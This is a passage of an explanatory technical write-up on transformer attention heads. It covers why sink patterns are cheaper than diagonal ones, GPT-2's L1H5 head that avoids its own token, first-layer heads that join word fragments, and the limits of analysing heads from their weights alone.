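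The construction needs a separate head for every neuron. A layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads, and converting its feedforward part would add 49,152 more, each with an internal dimension of 1. The construction also uses an unusual mask. The query and key weights can implement this mask if every position is labelled in the residual stream and a large number is added to the permitted scores, but in Huben and Morris's example for a model like GPT-2, that number is more than a billion. They warn that such weights would interact badly with common training methods that penalise large weights or randomly switch off parts of the network.

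The paper doesn't train a model this way, so its proof establishes only that heads attending to their own position and a fixed token can do a feedforward layer's work. An ordinary head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions but only one attention weight on its own position, so it can scale its whole OV map up or down but can't control 64 neurons separately. A model that already has thousands of neurons per layer would gain little from using a dozen heads this way.

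### Sinks are often cheaper than diagonals

A head may also attend to its own position because there is no useful information for it to take from other positions. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, found that giving heads in trained models uniform attention made the vectors at different positions markedly more alike. A head can avoid mixing vectors in this way by attending to a sink or to its own position.

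If the start token's value is zero, attending to it leaves the current vector unchanged, whereas attending to the current position i adds W_OV x_i. A head could attend to the current position and write nothing only if its OV map turned x_i into zero, but then a later position couldn't use the same head to copy that token. For a task in which a head must write nothing at some positions and copy earlier tokens at others, Súkeník and colleagues prove that in the optimal solution, the inactive positions attend only to the start token. The proof assumes, among other things, that the outputs span as many dimensions as the inputs.

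Súkeník and colleagues found that 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B put at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal. To explain why sinks are more common, they compare the weights that each pattern requires. Training usually penalises large weights, and for the product W_QK = W_QᵀW_K the penalty amounts to the sum of the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in each independent direction.

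Suppose a text has n tokens with orthogonal vectors, and the preferred position must score κ higher than the rest. In a sink, every query matches the same key, which a matrix with a single singular value of κ√n can produce. In a diagonal, every query matches a different key, which takes n singular values of κ. With n = 100, the singular values sum to 10κ for the sink and 100κ for the diagonal.

This comparison leaves out what the head writes. If the transformation W_OV x_i is useful, a model with a sink has to get it from the feedforward part, which then has more to compute. Súkeník and colleagues therefore analysed one head followed by a feedforward part on a task where the transformation is useful. Each token is either dormant, in which case the block must double its vector, or copying, in which case the block must add the previous token's vector to it. Under the diagonal solution, the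 head doubles a dormant vector by attending to itself with an OV map that acts as the identity, since I + I = 2I. Under the sink solution, the head writes nothing at dormant tokens and the feedforward part does the doubling. In both solutions, copying tokens attend to the previous position.

The proof assumes that token vectors are at right angles to each other and to the position vectors, that position vectors are well spread out, and that a single linear map can pick out the previous position. Measuring cost as the sum of squared weights, any diagonal solution costs at least

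L_diag = 2√(2/3) κ √( m r (T − 1)(T − 2) / (dB) ).

Here T is the length of the text, d the dimension of the vectors and r the number of dimensions that position vectors occupy. B ≥ 1 measures how unevenly they are spread, and m is the smaller of C, the number of copying tokens in the vocabulary, and D, the number of dormant ones. Some sink solution costs at most

U_sink = (2κ/√d) [2Lr/γ + √(2D)(1 + 1/γ)] + (5 + 25C)(r + D) + 27C,

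where γ ≤ 1 measures how clearly the map separates the previous position from others, and L ≥ 1 limits the map's size. If U_sink is below L_diag, the sink is cheaper.

The theorem guarantees this only for fairly long texts. With d = 100, r = 80, κ = 10 and five tokens of each kind, U_sink is about 11,500 even if B, L and γ all take their most favourable value, 1. L_diag doesn't reach that figure until the text has about 350 tokens. For very long texts the difference is large, because with suitably chosen position vectors the sink's cost grows no faster than the logarithm of T, while the diagonal's grows in proportion to T.

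Súkeník and colleagues also trained single blocks on this task with each pattern, again with five tokens of each kind. The table gives the estimated growth of the cost as a power of text length. The position vectors took up more dimensions as the text grew to 100 tokens, and the number of dimensions stayed fixed after that.

| Text length | Sink | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 tokens | T^0.85 | T^1.87 |
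| Above 100 tokens | T^0.09 | T^0.94 |

Above 100 tokens, doubling the length thus raises the sink's cost by about 6% and the diagonal's by about 92%.

A second task makes the tokens harder to tell apart. Dormant tokens come in groups that share a common direction and differ only by a small component of relative size δ. Copying tokens collect the average of the earlier dormant tokens in their group, much as the last piece of a word might collect the earlier pieces. A diagonal requires each dormant token to attend to itself rather than to its near-identical neighbours. The lower bound on the diagonal's cost grows with 1/δ², so halving δ quadruples the bound if the differences cover the same number of dimensions. In the trained blocks, the diagonal's cost rose as the tokens became harder to tell apart, while the sink's cost stayed the same.

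These results concern the smallest weights that work for a single head, and ordinary training may not find them. They also assume absolute position vectors, and Súkeník and colleagues leave a full comparison with rotary encoding to future work. Rotary encoding could let a head produce a diagonal with smaller weights, because a component shared by all queries and keys can favour a distance of zero without identifying individual tokens. But the models with the smallest and largest shares of diagonal heads in the count, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B respectively, both use rotary encoding, so the encoding can't be the only factor.

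If a model has an easier way to write nothing, a clean diagonal suggests that what the head writes is useful. Removing what the heads read from the current position damaged the two Qwen3 models, which is consistent with this. The diagonal is only suggestive, though, because one left over from early training would look the same.

### A head that avoids its own token

Some heads have weights that work against attention to the current token. GPT-2 small's L1H5, a head in the second layer, connects words of the same category, so "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "red" to "blue" and "green". But "cat" doesn't attend to itself or to another "cat". If the text contains no other word from the category, the head attends to the start token.

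The researchers who analysed L1H5 first looked for the inputs that its attention needs. On a prompt of shuffled colours, animals, numbers and other words, they replaced the output of each earlier component with its average and measured how much attention still went to words of the same category. Removing the position embeddings or the first attention layer made almost no difference. The token embedding and the first feedforward part were enough, so they represented each token t by

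E(t) = W_E(t) + MLP₀(W_E(t)),

which is McDougall and colleagues' effective embedding plus the raw embedding. They could then calculate a score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary without running the model on any text.

To explain why tokens don't attend to themselves, they split the matrix that produces the scores into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. The antisymmetric part always gives a token a score of zero with itself. The symmetric part has eigenvectors p_k, directions that it only stretches or flips, and eigenvalues λ_k, the factors by which it does so. The score of x with y under this part is

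Σ_k λ_k (p_k·x)(p_k·y).

For a token with itself, this becomes Σ_k λ_k (p_k·x)², so every negative eigenvalue can only lower the score.

Suppose one direction records whether a word is a colour, with eigenvalue 1, and another records which colour it is, with eigenvalue −2. Let "red" be (2, 1), "blue" (2, −1) and "cat" (0, 0). "Red" then scores 4 + 2 = 6 with "blue", 4 − 2 = 2 with itself and 0 with "cat". If these are the only three tokens, the softmax puts about 98% of the attention from "red" on "blue". The positive eigenvalue raises the scores between colours, and the negative one lowers a colour's score with itself.

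The researchers computed 64 eigenvalues for L1H5, and 33 were negative. That count is weak evidence on its own, because about half of a random matrix's eigenvalues would be negative too. They got better evidence by shrinking the negative eigenvalues or reversing their sign, which made tokens score higher with themselves and left the categories intact. But they changed a table of scores rather than a running model, so they didn't measure the effect on the model's predictions.

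Liu (2026), in *Sparse attention 2*, found the same mechanism in a much smaller model trained to copy the first of two tokens. The model had no position information, so it couldn't select the earlier token by its position. Its token vectors settled on a circle, and its attention score for two tokens became roughly −(a² + b²) times their dot product, with a around 14 and b around 3. On a circle, a vector's dot product with itself is the largest possible, so the current token got the lowest score and attention went to the other one. With longer texts, the model could still avoid attending to the current token but couldn't tell the earlier ones apart.

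Each of L1H5's attention scores depends almost entirely on the identities of two tokens, the current one and one from the context. This makes the head hard to classify by its weights, because dependence on token identities might suggest current-token behaviour. At "red", the head writes one vector if "blue" came earlier and another if "green" did. In a text with no other colour, it attends to the start token at "red" and always writes the same vector. An experimenter who tested only such texts could mistake L1H5 for a head that computes a current-token function.

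### Joining word fragments

First-layer heads have a good reason to read neighbouring tokens, because tokenizers split many words into pieces that mean little on their own. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for this function in the first-layer weights of GPT-2 small. The input there is only a token embedding e plus a position embedding p, divided by their spread σ, so the score of position j for position i splits exactly into six terms:

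(e_i W e_j + p_i W p_j + p_i W e_j + e_i W p_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + (b e_j + b p_j) / σ_j.

W combines the query and key weights, and b comes from the query bias. The first term measures how well the two tokens match, and the second measures how well their positions match.

They fixed the current token, used the first term alone to score all 50,257 possible earlier tokens, and compared those scores with how often each token precedes the current one in OpenWebText. For "iens", head L0H7 gave its highest scores to " sap" and "Al", which complete " sapiens" and "Aliens". They summarised each head by a number that is 1 if the scores rank common predecessors perfectly and 0.5 if the ranking is no better than chance. The number was 0.88 for L0H7 and above 0.5 for eight of the layer's twelve heads.

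The sum of the two position terms also concentrates attention on the last few tokens. One term rises steadily towards the current position, and the other oscillates. A head that favours both common predecessors and nearby positions is well suited to joining fragments, and its output at "iens" then depends on which fragment came before.

Newer models have such heads too. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability" and from "776" to "1" in "1776". The head also attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. A test that used only ordinary whole words would miss most of this behaviour.

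L0H1 is different. It scored 0.40 on common predecessors, and its token term is highest when the two tokens are identical. Hayes and colleagues used its nearly diagonal pattern as an example, and Thornton classed it as positional. But Kamoda and colleagues' weights suggest that the diagonal comes mainly from matching tokens rather than position. GPT-2 divides scores by 8 before the softmax, so a lead of 100 in the token term multiplies the attention weight by e^12.5, or about 270,000. The position term varies by about 40, which gives a factor of only about 150.

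If the diagonal comes from token matching, L0H1 should also attend to earlier copies of the current token, with position affecting how much attention each copy gets. Averages over ordinary text might hide this, since every token matches itself but only some have earlier copies. Testing the head on text with many repeated words would distinguish the two explanations.

### What weights leave open

A head's weights determine the score for any pair of inputs, but the attention weight also depends on every other token in the text. Analysing one term at a time can mislead. From the position terms alone, Kamoda and colleagues predicted that L0H1's attention at position 500 would be spread over nearby tokens. On real text, most of it went to position 500 itself, because the token term dominated. Their analysis also doesn't explain how heads avoid joining neighbours when the current word is a single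 token.

Close analysis of a head's internal features can still miss limits on when the head acts. The features that Luger and colleagues traced for the year-joining head suggested that it handled every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

In later layers, the token table can fail entirely. Luger and colleagues also studied a head in the middle of Haiku 3.5 that tends to attend between places that don't belong together. In 98% of 185 artificial sentences that listed four of a country's cities and one foreign city, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. On real text, the same head once attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had read the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the position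 of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The token table would not predict this, since the token "a" has nothing to do with Zambia.

The OV map has a similar limitation, because later parts of the model read the sum of all the heads' outputs. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors, and finds that the task constrains only the heads' combined contribution, so a single head need not correspond to a single factor. Two diagonal heads with OV maps W and −W would each seem to transform the current token strongly, but their outputs would cancel. Several heads can also share one transformation, as may happen with the current-token features in Anthropic's transcoders. An experimenter can check for cancellation and sharing by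 adding the heads' outputs on real text and ablating the heads both individually and together.
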